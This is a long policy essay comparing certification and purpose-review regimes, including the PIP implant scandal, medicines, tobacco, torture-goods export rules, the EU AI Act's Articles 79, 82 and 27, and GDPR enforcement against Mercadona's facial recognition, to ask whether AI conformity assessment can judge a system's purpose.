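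ISO 9001 requires a company to find out what its customers need, control its design and production, and correct the causes of defects. A good-quality artillery shell leaves the barrel intact and explodes when it should. Gunners want this, and people living near the target should too, since a shell that fails to explode can kill a child years later. But the standard doesn't restrict whom an army may shell.

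Some scopes are much less specific. TQCS International (2026) certified an Australian subsidiary of L3Harris, an American defence contractor, for making "electronic and mechanical products", a description that would also fit a maker of household appliances. BSI's *Certificate of Registration* (2024) for Elbit's British subsidiary refers to "complex defence and security programmes". A clearer scope tells readers more about what a company makes, but it doesn't mean the auditor approves of the business any more.

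Governments decide where weapons may go. A 2007 law requires Israeli arms exporters to get a licence from the defence ministry. In September 2024 the British government suspended about 30 of roughly 350 licences for military exports to Israel because it saw a clear risk that Israeli forces might use the equipment in serious violations of humanitarian law. Ministers did not have to find any fault in the parts, and the suspension did not threaten the exporters' ISO 9001 certificates. Treaties ban some weapons completely, but only for the states that have joined them, and Israel has not joined the treaty banning cluster munitions.

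### Gun barrels and roulette machines

British law prohibits selling a gun that has not passed proof. Proof houses in London and Birmingham fire a cartridge that produces a pressure at least 25% above the normal maximum, examine the gun for damage, and stamp it if it survives. The test checks whether the gun is safe for the person firing it and does not cover what the gun will be used for.

The police consider the safety of people other than the gun's owner. Anyone who wants a rifle must give the police a good reason, such as deer stalking or target shooting, and the police must be satisfied that the applicant is not a danger to the public. Parliament can also ban a type of gun altogether. It banned almost all private handguns in 1997, after a man shot dead sixteen children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane, although the pistols were no more likely than before to blow up when fired.

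Proof testing can safely ignore purpose because the police consider the buyer's purpose separately, before the buyer takes the gun home. Few shooters would confuse a proof mark with a firearm certificate. Most AI systems have no equivalent of the police check. An employer in the EU, for example, usually won't have to give any official a good reason for using hiring software before starting to use it.

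Gambling machines are a closer parallel to AI, because the harm comes from software that works properly. Test laboratories check that a machine's results are statistically random and that it pays out at the odds it advertises. British betting shops used to have terminals on which a customer could stake £100 on roulette every 20 seconds. The wheel had 37 numbers and the machine paid winners as if it had 36, so it kept an average of 1/37 of each stake. Someone who bet the maximum without a break could expect to lose:

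£100 × 180 spins × 1/37 ≈ £486 an hour

In April 2019 the government cut the maximum stake to £2, which reduced the expected loss to £9.73 an hour. The results were as random as before, so a laboratory could truthfully have passed the machine at either stake. Ministers had to decide how much harm to gamblers was too much, and their decision lost bookmakers a good deal of income. Norway had gone further in 2007, when it took slot machines away from private operators.

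Players are still better off with the testing laboratories, since a rigged machine would be worse than a fair one. Accuracy tests for AI help in a similar way, and they also leave someone else to decide how much is put at risk.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, sold breast implants around the world. Its notified body, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also examined the design file and issued a design certificate in March 2004.

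The file listed the implants' filling as an approved silicone gel made by Nusil, an American supplier. But the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) recounts that PIP had been using an unauthorised gel since October 2002. Its employees hid this gel when they heard that an audit was coming. TÜV had therefore approved a design that PIP was often not using.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records that TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors, counts thirteen checks between October 1997 and January 2010, none of which found a breach of the rules. The French medicines agency discovered the fraud when it inspected the factory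 in March 2010, after an abnormal number of implants had ruptured.

Le Quotidien du Médecin puts the number of women affected at 400,000, mostly in Latin America, and the number of implants sold between 2001 and 2010 at nearly a million. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) puts the number of women at about 300,000, in as many as 65 countries. In France, more than half of the 30,000 women with PIP implants had them removed. By 2015 the French health authorities had counted 7,500 women with problems such as leaking gel, infection or inflammation.

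### What the courts decided

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had looked at the delivery notes and invoices. The German courts asked the EU Court of Justice what a notified body has to do.

In February 2017, the Court of Justice ruled (C-219/15) that notified bodies had no general duty under the rules of the time to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. However, a notified body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that the role of notified bodies is to protect the people who receive the devices, but it left their liability to national law. The German Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's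 claim a few months later.

The French courts took longer and reached the opposite conclusion. A court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013 and, according to the Assemblée nationale, awarded €3,000 to each woman who had sued. An appeal court reversed this ruling in 2015, and the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, annulled the reversal in 2018. In a separate case brought by more than 20,000 women, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) held TÜV liable because it had missed an obvious mismatch between PIP's gel purchases and its production. DW reports that more than 13,000 women were to receive €3,000 each, and that the court rejected over 6,200 other claims for lack of evidence.

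PIP's recorded gel purchases did not match its implant production. The company deleted records of its unauthorised gel purchases from its database but did not falsify the figures for Nusil gel. Those figures fell sharply from 2002, and in 2004 PIP bought no Nusil gel, yet it made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years combined.

TÜV argued that comparing purchases with production was complicated, because PIP bought many materials, made several kinds of implant and kept stocks. It also said that the rupture rate up to 2007, about 0.04%, was normal for silicone implants. Stocks could explain a dip in purchases, but a year with no purchases and record production should have prompted questions. In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had breached its duties. The court noted that the auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department, and that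 the anomaly justified an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud.

The Cour de cassation overturned part of the Aix ruling, which had held TÜV responsible for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began. In *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the court also rejected a Paris ruling that had limited TÜV's liability to the period from September 2006, because warning signs had appeared earlier. It sent the remaining questions to a court in Lyon. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further rulings from 2024 that a certifier can be liable in such cases.

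TÜV's lawyer complained that the real culprit, PIP's founder Jean-Claude Mas, was missing from the case. Mas received a four-year sentence in 2016 for fraud, including fraud against TÜV, and died in 2019. The complaint is fair about blame, but if certifiers catch only honest mistakes, their certificates are least reliable for the companies that most need checking.

### A failure of checking

The problem in the PIP case was inadequate checking rather than a harmful purpose. The law allowed breast implants, and the rules already required PIP to use the gel described in its file. An unannounced visit would have been enough to enforce that requirement. But more visits to the Lyon company that sells social scoring software would only confirm that the software scores citizens as the company says it does.

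AI assessments could fail the way PIP's did. A provider could submit a carefully tested model to its notified body and sell customers a cheaper one. This fraud is easier to commit with software, because there is no physical material to hide, but it may also be easier to detect, because an assessor could obtain a copy from a customer and compare it with the version the provider submitted. However, most providers of high-risk systems will assess themselves, so there will be no outside assessor to make the comparison.

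After the scandal, the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years. The European Commission (2025) has since proposed to simplify the rules and reduce the burden on manufacturers. TÜV-Verband, an association of German certifiers, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the proposal would largely abolish unannounced audits, so inspectors would often find defects only after a suspicion arose or someone was hurt. Certifiers earn money from audits, and TÜV Rheinland belongs to the association, but PIP is a good example of the problem the association describes.

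MedTech Europe (2026), which represents manufacturers, says notified bodies could still make unannounced visits and would focus their checks on riskier companies. That could be efficient if notified bodies can tell which companies are riskier. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* adds that the Commission could set rules on how notified bodies carry out these visits, so the reform's effect would depend partly on rules that don't exist yet.

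### Four regimes that go further

The four regimes in the table go beyond checking whether a maker followed its own design.

| Regime | Question | Evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines in the EU | Do the benefits for a stated condition outweigh the risks? | Quality tests, laboratory and animal studies, clinical trials | The European Commission on the European Medicines Agency's advice, or a national authority |
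| Devices without a medical purpose in the EU | Is the product free of risk, or is the risk within the maximum that is acceptable? | Risk management records and clinical data | The manufacturer, usually with a notified body |
| New tobacco products in the US | Is allowing sales appropriate for the protection of public health? | Studies of the product and its likely effect on users and non-users | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
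| Goods for torture or execution leaving or entering the EU | Does the product have any other practical use? | Whether the product is on the EU's list | EU legislators and the Commission write the list, and national authorities apply it |

Public bodies make the main decision about medicines, tobacco and torture goods. Private certifiers have a large role only under the rules for devices without a medical purpose, where legislators have already accepted the devices' purposes.

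### Medicines

Regulators approve a medicine for particular conditions, and they may approve it for one condition but not another. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. More than 10,000 babies were born with malformations before the company withdrew it in 1961. In 2008 the EU authorised thalidomide for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, with strict precautions against pregnancy. Approving or banning the drug for every use would have been wrong for one of these groups of patients.

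To get an authorisation, a company must show that the medicine is of good quality, that it works, and that its benefits outweigh its risks. For a new drug, this normally means years of trials on patients. The existing EU medicines rules apply for now, though the European Parliament approved new ones in November 2026 (Euronews, *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?*, 2026).

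Approval by condition is attractive for AI because it would deal with systems that serve many purposes. A regulator could approve a chatbot for supporting people with depression and refuse to approve the same model for examining asylum applications. Researchers could test the depression claim quite well in a clinical trial by randomly assigning patients to the chatbot or to ordinary care and comparing their symptoms.

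A general chatbot has too many uses for anyone to run a trial of each, and the provider might replace the model before the trials finished. Regulators could require trials for only a few serious uses, but people would still use the chatbot for the others. Medicines have a similar problem because doctors may prescribe them for conditions the regulator never assessed, although a doctor must at least judge that the prescription is a good idea.

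The benefit-risk test also relies on the same patient getting the benefit and taking the risk, and generally being able to refuse the treatment. When a supermarket chain uses software to score job interviews, the chain saves time and the applicants take the risk. A trial could estimate how many good applicants the software rejects, but not how many of those rejections are justified by faster hiring.

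A more basic limit on the comparison is that medicines regulators assess net benefit but hardly ever need to ask whether curing a disease is a decent aim. The arguments over the most disputed AI systems are about whether their aims are decent.

### Devices without a medical purpose

Because *Brain Products* made classification depend on the maker's stated purpose, a company selling injections for smoothing wrinkles could avoid the medical rules by describing them as cosmetic, even though the injections would carry the same physical risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) closes this gap for six groups of products listed in its Annex XVI. The Finnish regulator's page *Products without a medical purpose* gives examples such as fillers and equipment for removing fat, tattoos or body hair. The list also includes certain contact lenses, implants that change the body's shape,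 and some brain stimulation equipment.

Under the regulation, the risks of a medical device must be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to the patient. Section 9 of Annex I instead requires an Annex XVI product, which has no medical purpose, to present no risk, or no more than the "maximum acceptable risk" consistent with a high level of protection. The regulation therefore allows the product's purpose but does not count it as a benefit that can offset risk. A manufacturer of facial fillers, for example, cannot argue that a smoother forehead makes up for a small chance of blindness.

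The main weakness is that nobody has set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2346* (2022) requires the manufacturer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk in a plan. The manufacturer then estimates and reduces the risks in much the same way as under Article 9 of the AI Act. If all the existing trials concern medical devices, the manufacturer should generally run its own, because products without a medical purpose are rarely equivalent to medical devices. The instructions must explain the remaining risks clearly enough for consumers to make an informed decision. These rules have applied since June 2023, although some older products can stay on sale until June 2028 while their makers complete trials and assessments.

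The useful part for AI is the rule that assessors cannot count certain benefits. Under that rule, the company that reads audiences' faces at film screenings could not defend the intrusion by pointing to better films or higher profits. A lot of commercial surveillance might look less acceptable if assessors had to disregard what the customer gained from it.

The film company would still need to know how much intrusion is too much, and a clinical investigation can count burns and infections but not violations of privacy. Article 9 has the same gap. The comparison is weaker still because consent differs between the two cases. Someone who wants fuller lips can read the instructions and decide against treatment, but a shopper may not know that a camera is reading their face.

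The Commission can add new product groups to Annex XVI to protect health and safety, but only if the products resemble medical devices in their characteristics and risks. An equivalent power for AI would need a different trigger, because a system that harms people in a new way may not resemble anything already listed.

### New tobacco products

Under a 2009 American law, the FDA must refuse a new tobacco product unless the applicant shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency considers the whole population, including people who don't use the product. It has to estimate how many smokers the product would make more likely to quit and how many other people it would make more likely to start.

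Suppose a new e-cigarette leads 10,000 smokers to switch, and each gains two years of healthy life on average. It also attracts 15,000 teenagers who would never have smoked, and each loses half a year.

| Teenagers who start | Years gained by smokers | Years lost by teenagers | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 20,000 | 7,500 | +12,500 |
| 40,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 | −5,000 |

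The e-cigarette is the same in every row, so even a perfect factory inspection could not distinguish the rows, though flavours and advertising could. The FDA has refused many sweet-flavoured liquids, including one called "Jimmy The Juice Man Peachy Strawberry", because the companies hadn't shown enough extra benefit for adult smokers to justify the risk to young people. In April 2025 the Supreme Court largely sided with the agency when the makers challenged its decisions.

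The test applies only to products that were not on the American market on 15 February 2007, so the cigarettes sold at the time never had to pass it. Congress also forbade the FDA to ban cigarettes altogether. A new product can therefore face a stricter test than an older, more dangerous one. The AI Act's grace period gives systems already on the market a similar advantage, though with less risk to life.

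Among AI products, companion chatbots may suit this approach best. A health authority could assess whether they help lonely adults and whether they draw children away from their friends, which would also affect friends who don't use the chatbots. The evidence would be uncertain, but the FDA already has to make decisions about vaping products using uncertain forecasts of teenage use.

The approach is much less suitable for general systems. If an authority added up all the effects of a popular chatbot, the benefits of a billion harmless conversations could easily outweigh the harm from a few thousand terrible ones. The authority would have to assess particular uses separately, as medicines regulators do, and would then face the same problem of numbers.

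Rights are harder to include in the calculation. The e-cigarette calculation works because everyone's gains and losses are measured in years of healthy life. Facial recognition in shops might prevent 300 assaults a year and scan the faces of two million people who have done nothing wrong, and there is no agreed way to weigh an assault against a scan. An authority could still usefully check the estimate of 300, because if the cameras prevented only three assaults, the argument for scanning everyone would be very weak.

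### Thumbscrews and anaesthetics

The EU's 2019 regulation on torture goods lists products, such as gallows, electric chairs, thumbscrews and spiked batons, that have no practical use except execution, torture or other cruel treatment. European companies may not export them or help others trade them between countries outside the EU, except for display in museums because of their historical significance. Exporters cannot avoid the ban by showing that a product is well made or that their customers are satisfied.

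This is the clearest judgement about purpose in the four regimes, and the easiest to apply, because a customs officer only has to recognise the product. A few AI systems could be judged the same way. An app that undresses people in photographs without their consent, like a thumbscrew, has practically no respectable uses. But most AI systems that worry people have many respectable uses, and so do the models they are built on.

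The regulation treats products with both sorts of use differently. Some American prisons used barbiturate anaesthetics for lethal injections, and in December 2011 the EU began requiring a licence to export such drugs, including thiopental. Hospitals need anaesthetics, so a ban would have harmed patients. Licensing lets officials consider who the buyer is and what the drug is for.

A similar licence for facial recognition could distinguish a museum that wants to sort its photographs from a police force that wants to identify protesters. Officials could refuse one customer without banning the software for everyone, and nobody would have to assign a monetary value to privacy. But the authority would have to rely on what it knew about the buyer, and it might be wrong or under pressure to help an exporter.

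Enforcement would also be harder than with drugs. A prison eventually runs out of thiopental and has to apply again. But police who obtain facial recognition software to find missing children can keep it, copy it and use it to identify demonstrators, unless the supplier runs the system on its own servers and can cut off access.

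## Reviews and powers that can stop a compliant system

Officials can refuse an export licence without finding any defect in the product. EU market surveillance authorities will have a power that looks similar under Article 82 of the AI Act, which lets them act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. Suppose that in 2029 the film-screening software has a valid certificate and a CE marking. A viewer complains after learning that the studio has kept a record of them crying at a test screening.

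### From a complaint to the Commission's decision

Under Article 79, if the authority has sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the whole Act. It must pay particular attention to vulnerable groups and, if fundamental rights are at risk, cooperate with the national bodies that protect them (European Commission, *Article 79*). The next step depends on whether the system complies.

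| | The system breaks the rules (Article 79) | The system complies but presents a risk (Article 82) |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority can order | Correction, withdrawal or recall | "All appropriate measures" to remove the risk |
| Time limit for the company | At most 15 working days | Whatever the authority sets |
| If the company does nothing | The authority restricts, bans, withdraws or recalls the system provisionally | Not specified |
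| Review | Other countries and the Commission have three months to object, or 30 days for a banned practice | The Commission reviews every order, with no fixed deadline |

If the officials find that the screening company has met every requirement but its system still poses a risk, the European Commission's *Article 82* requires them to consult the body responsible for the right at stake, probably the data protection authority. They then order the company to remove the risk from every copy it has supplied in the EU. The member state immediately informs the Commission and the other member states. The Commission then consults the countries and companies concerned, decides whether the order is justified, and can propose different measures. Article 82 does not specify what happens to an order that the Commission rejects, though the officials would presumably have to lift it.

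The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office the same powers over the systems it supervises. If the Office used Article 82, the Commission would apparently have to review an order from its own staff.

The viewer cannot insist on any of this. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, people can complain if they have grounds to think someone has infringed the Act, and nobody has infringed it here. The authority could still act on what the viewer told it.

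### Whether an order can reach the purpose

An authority could quite easily use Article 82 to demand better safeguards. It could order the screening company to delete images immediately, report only totals for the whole audience, or stop offering the software for children's films. Article 82 is harder to use if the authority objects to reading viewers' faces at all, because the only way to remove that risk is to remove the function. The authority could argue that "all appropriate measures" then include removing it.

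The company could make two arguments from the wording. First, Article 79 lists withdrawal and recall among the authority's options but Article 82 does not, which may mean that legislators expected compliant systems to stay on sale in some form. Second, Article 79 takes its definition of risk from a 2019 regulation on market surveillance (European Union, 2024, with later amendments). Under that regulation, a product presents a risk if the potential harm exceeds what is "reasonable and acceptable in relation to its intended purpose". The company could argue that some intrusion is normal for software whose purpose is to read emotions.

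Courts may well side with the company. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, expects the EU Court of Justice to treat action under Article 79 as an exception to the rule that companies may sell products with a CE marking. The court interprets such exceptions strictly, so the authority would have to prove that its order was necessary and proportionate, even if the order was meant to protect fundamental rights. The company could also invoke its own fundamental freedom to conduct a business. Gill-Pedro admits that this prediction is partly speculative, since Article 79 was not yet in force at the time of writing. But the reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to Article 82, where the authority concedes that the company has followed the rules.

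Conceding that a system complies also helps the authority. A system that follows harmonised standards is presumed to conform, and an authority using Article 79 may have to rebut that presumption. Under Article 82, it can accept that the system conforms and argue only that it is dangerous.

An authority will therefore probably be able to restrict a particular product's purpose, but not to ban a use that legislators put on the high-risk list. The authority would need the Commission's agreement, and the Commission proposed most of that list.

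How much Article 82 adds depends on how courts interpret Article 9. If they decide that a provider may not sell a system with an unacceptable residual risk, an authority that objects to the risk can treat the system as non-compliant and use the stronger powers in Article 79. Article 82 matters more if courts let providers disregard risks they cannot reduce.

### What authorities can do before December 2027

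Articles 79 and 82 have applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 82 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, so authorities probably can't use it before then. They can already use Article 79 against banned practices and breaches of the disclosure rules.

Even after those dates, Article 82 will not cover a therapy chatbot that is harmful but not high-risk. It may not cover older systems either, because the grace period, read literally, exempts the unchanged CV-sorting software of 2027 from Article 82 as well as from the conformity assessment. A court might read the grace period more narrowly, because the recitals explain it as relief from new requirements and certification, and exempting a product that turns out to be dangerous would go further than that.

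General product law provides a partial fallback. Article 16 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires authorities to act if a product is liable to compromise the health or safety of its users, even when they use it as intended. That would cover an AI system that gives its user an electric shock, but it would be hard to apply to hiring software, because the users are recruiters and the worst effects are on applicants.

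These powers also depend on member states appointing authorities to use them, which they had to do by 2 August 2025. In April 2026 the Commission's list showed a single point of contact for only eight of the 27 countries, and three of those appointments were awaiting final adoption.

### The same clause in older product law

Article 82 follows a standard clause in EU product law. The European Union's *Directive 2014/35/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) contains a version for electrical equipment that complies with the directive but endangers people, domestic animals or property. Unlike Article 82, that version names withdrawal and recall, so an authority could take a compliant appliance off the market more confidently than compliant software.

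Examples of authorities using the clause are hard to find, perhaps because they seldom need it. The requirements for electrical products are broad, so an authority that thinks a product is dangerous can usually find a requirement that the product breaches. In September 2023, for example, the French radio spectrum agency ordered Apple to stop selling the iPhone 12, which had been on the market with a CE marking for almost three years. The agency had measured limb absorption of radio energy at 5.74 watts per kilogram, above the limit of 4, so it could treat the phone as non-compliant. Apple dealt with the problem through a software update.

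Even a successful order may therefore end in an update to the product, and there is little precedent for using the clause against a product's purpose. Radiation measurements would not have helped an authority that objected to telephones in general.

### Impact assessments by deployers

The AI Act also requires some deployers to consider people's rights before they start using a high-risk system. The duty under Article 27 to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment was not in the Commission's original proposal. The European Parliament wanted it for all deployers of high-risk systems, but negotiations with the Council reduced it to these groups:

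- public bodies
- private organisations that provide public services
- companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, such as banks
- companies that use AI to assess risks and set prices for life or health insurance

The European Commission's *Recital 96* lists education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services. Article 27 leaves out critical infrastructure, such as water supply, and most private employers. A city council that scores job interviews with software therefore has to assess the effect on applicants' rights, but a supermarket chain using the same software does not.

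Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, the council must complete the assessment before it starts using the system. It must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, and whom this is likely to affect. It must also identify the specific risks of harm to those people and explain how humans will oversee the system and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It can reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment. Public bodies must also put a summary of the findings in the EU database, except for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control.

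Then the council sends the results to the market surveillance authority. The council does not have to wait for a reply, because the authority has no power to approve or refuse the assessment. The assessment does not have to conclude whether the use is necessary or proportionate. A council could write that the software will unfairly reject some nervous applicants, describe its complaints procedure, and then start using the software.

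Applicants don't have a veto either. The recital suggests that deployers could involve representatives of the people affected but does not require it, and disability organisations criticised the Act for this. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) questions how well such assessments protect people and argues that AI can affect more rights than the 23 the Act identifies. A longer list of rights would make assessments more thorough but wouldn't give anyone a veto.

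The council itself can still refuse to use the system, however, and Gill-Pedro thinks this is more important than it sounds. The Act sets both a minimum and a maximum for what a country may demand of providers. Gill-Pedro argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum for deployers, so a public body can ask tougher questions than the Act requires, including whether it should use the system at all. No provider has a right to a customer, and a council that declines hiring software doesn't keep the product out of the country.

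This argument is convincing for a single council. It is less certain for a government that bans all its agencies from using a type of system, because the Act's first recital prevents member states from restricting the use of AI unless the Act allows it. Gill-Pedro compares such decisions to rules about how shops sell goods, which the Court of Justice has largely left to national law since a 1993 case on selling at a loss. The court has not yet accepted this comparison for AI.

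The council will often do its assessment after it has chosen a supplier, spent money and promised savings. The officials who write the assessment may work for the person who promised those savings. They can still recommend abandoning the project, but doing so takes some courage.

### What rights authorities can demand

Article 77 of the AI Act lets national bodies that enforce EU law on fundamental rights, such as data protection authorities and equality bodies, obtain the documents that providers and deployers keep under the Act, if they need them for their work. Member states had to publish lists of these bodies by 2 November 2024.

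The Omnibus changed how rights bodies get documents. Under the original text, an equality body, for example, could demand documents under the Act directly and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Now it asks the authority, which must get them from the provider or deployer if necessary, without undue delay. The change spares companies duplicate requests but adds an intermediary. It also extends access beyond documents about the listed high-risk uses, requires authorities and rights bodies to help each other, and preserves any power rights bodies have under other laws to question companies directly.

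If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone has violated people's rights, the rights body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler (2025) point out in *Article 77. Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights*, a commentary on the original version, that Article 77 does not specify what kind of testing this includes. A test could reveal that hiring software marks down older applicants, but it is less helpful if the complaint is that nobody should be subject to the software even though it works as advertised.

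Article 77 does not grant the power to stop a system. Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*, a government guide, explains that a body's supervisory or enforcement powers must come from national legislation. These powers vary by body and country. For example, an equality body might be able to support a rejected applicant in court, while a data protection authority can ban the system's use.

### Purpose in data protection law

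The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the processing of personal data to have a legal basis as well as a specified and legitimate purpose. Most of the legal bases require the processing to be necessary for something.

A film studio might rely on its legitimate interests to justify reading viewers' faces, which involves three steps. First, the law must accept the interest. This is easy, because the Court of Justice held in 2024 that a purely commercial interest can qualify if it is not against the law. Second, reading faces must be necessary for that interest, so the studio has to explain why it couldn't use a questionnaire instead. Third, the viewers' interests and rights must not outweigh the studio's. A more accurate system helps at the second step, because inaccurate readings are unlikely to be necessary, but it may count against the studio at the third because it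 reveals more about viewers.

Most purposes pass the first step, so data protection law rarely prohibits a use because of its aim alone. More often, the use is unlawful because the aim does not justify the particular intrusion. That is still a judgement about whether the use is permissible, and neither the conformity assessment nor Article 27 requires anyone to make it.

If processing is likely to create a high risk for people, the organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before launch. The assessment must cover whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purpose. If a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, the organisation must also consult the data protection authority before launch. The authority has eight weeks to respond, can extend this by six weeks, and can prohibit the processing.

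This prior consultation is the nearest thing in general EU law to a purpose review for AI, but the organisation decides for itself whether a high risk remains. If it concludes that its safeguards are good enough, the authority may never see the assessment. Consultation can delay a launch by up to 14 weeks, so an organisation that judges its risks optimistically can launch sooner than one that judges them honestly.

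### Mercadona's cameras

The Spanish supermarket chain Mercadona began using facial recognition in dozens of its shops in 2020. The system compared the face of everyone who came in with a list of people whom criminal courts had ordered to stay away from the company's shops or staff. The company said the comparison took 0.3 seconds, after which the system deleted the faces of people who weren't on the list.

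In February 2021 a court in Barcelona refused to let Mercadona use facial recognition against two convicted robbers because it would protect the company's private interests, not the public interest. Later that year, Spain's data protection authority ordered the supermarket chain to suspend the whole system and set a fine of €3.15 million. Mercadona paid early, which reduced the fine to €2.52 million and ended the proceedings.

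The authority found that a restraining order against one shoplifter gave Mercadona no legal basis for processing the faces of all its other customers, including children, or of its employees. It did not need to find that the cameras had misidentified anyone. It also found that the company had collected more data than it needed and had not properly assessed the risks. About €2 million of the original fine was for processing without a legal basis, compared with €50,000 for the inadequate impact assessment.

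The system's speed, quick deletion and human checks on matches made the intrusion smaller, but they could not supply the missing legal basis. A certificate would not have supplied it either. Under the GDPR, even an officially approved data protection certificate doesn't reduce an organisation's responsibility to comply or limit the authority's powers, although the authority can take it into account when setting a fine. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has no special status in data protection law.

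The case looks very similar to that of Facewatch, whose purpose the British regulator accepted in 2023 after the company agreed to changes. Mercadona's list was arguably better because courts had put people on it. The same purpose was acceptable in Britain but unlawful in Spain partly because British law has a specific exception for using sensitive data to prevent or detect crime, and the Spanish authority found no equivalent that Mercadona could use. Companies may find this difference frustrating, but voters in either country can try to change the legislation that contributes to it.

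The decision stopped Mercadona from using the software, but the supplier could still sell it to customers with a better legal basis, because the GDPR places most duties on whoever uses the data. This is sensible for a product with both good and bad uses, but authorities have to deal with the bad uses one customer at a time, usually after they have started. The GDPR also does little to restrict a harmful system that does not process personal data.

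### Proposals for a licence before launch

Some scholars and politicians want a regulator or other independent body to judge a system's purpose before it goes on sale. The legal scholars Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose making high-risk AI unlawful by default. A developer would first have to show a regulator, among other things, that its system is accurate and fair and has a legitimate purpose. In the United States, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed in 2023 that an independent body should license powerful general-purpose models and high-risk uses such as facial recognition.

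Smaller versions already exist. The GDPR allows member states to require prior authorisation when an organisation processes personal data for a task in the public interest, such as social protection or public health. In Germany, an employer with a works council needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The council, which represents those employees, can refuse even if the technology works perfectly, and a conciliation board decides if the two sides cannot agree.

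The Act limits what a country may demand of providers, so a general licence would probably need new EU legislation rather than a national law. The Act does let countries adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers than its own.

Opponents object first to the cost. Suppose providers launch 3,000 high-risk systems a year in the EU and each review takes an official 20 working days. If each official works 200 days a year, the reviews would need 300 officials, and several governments have struggled even to appoint an authority. Small companies would also find it harder than large ones to pay for an application. Licensing only the most disputed 5% of systems would need 15 officials. Lawmakers could choose those systems by listing uses, as they did for the high-risk rules.

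Licensing a system's purpose need not delay every update, because the purpose changes much less often than the software. A company that retrains its model every month could not wait 14 weeks for each new version, but its licence could stay valid while it tested each version against the ordinary requirements. The regulator would need to review the licence only if the company wanted to do something new with the system or if the evidence of harm changed. The delay would still matter for a useful medical system, since patients would have to wait too.

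The objection about political control is the most serious. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended them. A licensing office under that government would presumably have approved the software, and it might have refused a licence to an organisation that wanted to use AI to investigate the police. A certifier that ignores purpose has no authority to block that organisation on such grounds, although it will not stop the facial recognition software either.

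Making the licensing body independent would help. EU law requires data protection authorities to be free of government instructions, and a licensing body could have the same protection. It could also be required to publish its reasons and to allow appeals by applicants and the people affected. Malgieri and Pasquale's opponents could reply that voters would find it harder to remove an independent body that makes bad decisions. Legislators could limit this problem by deciding whether to permit the most contested purposes themselves and leaving the body to apply those decisions to particular products. For example, if a law required the body to refuse licences for identifying peaceful protesters, it would not have to decide how much protest a country should tolerate.
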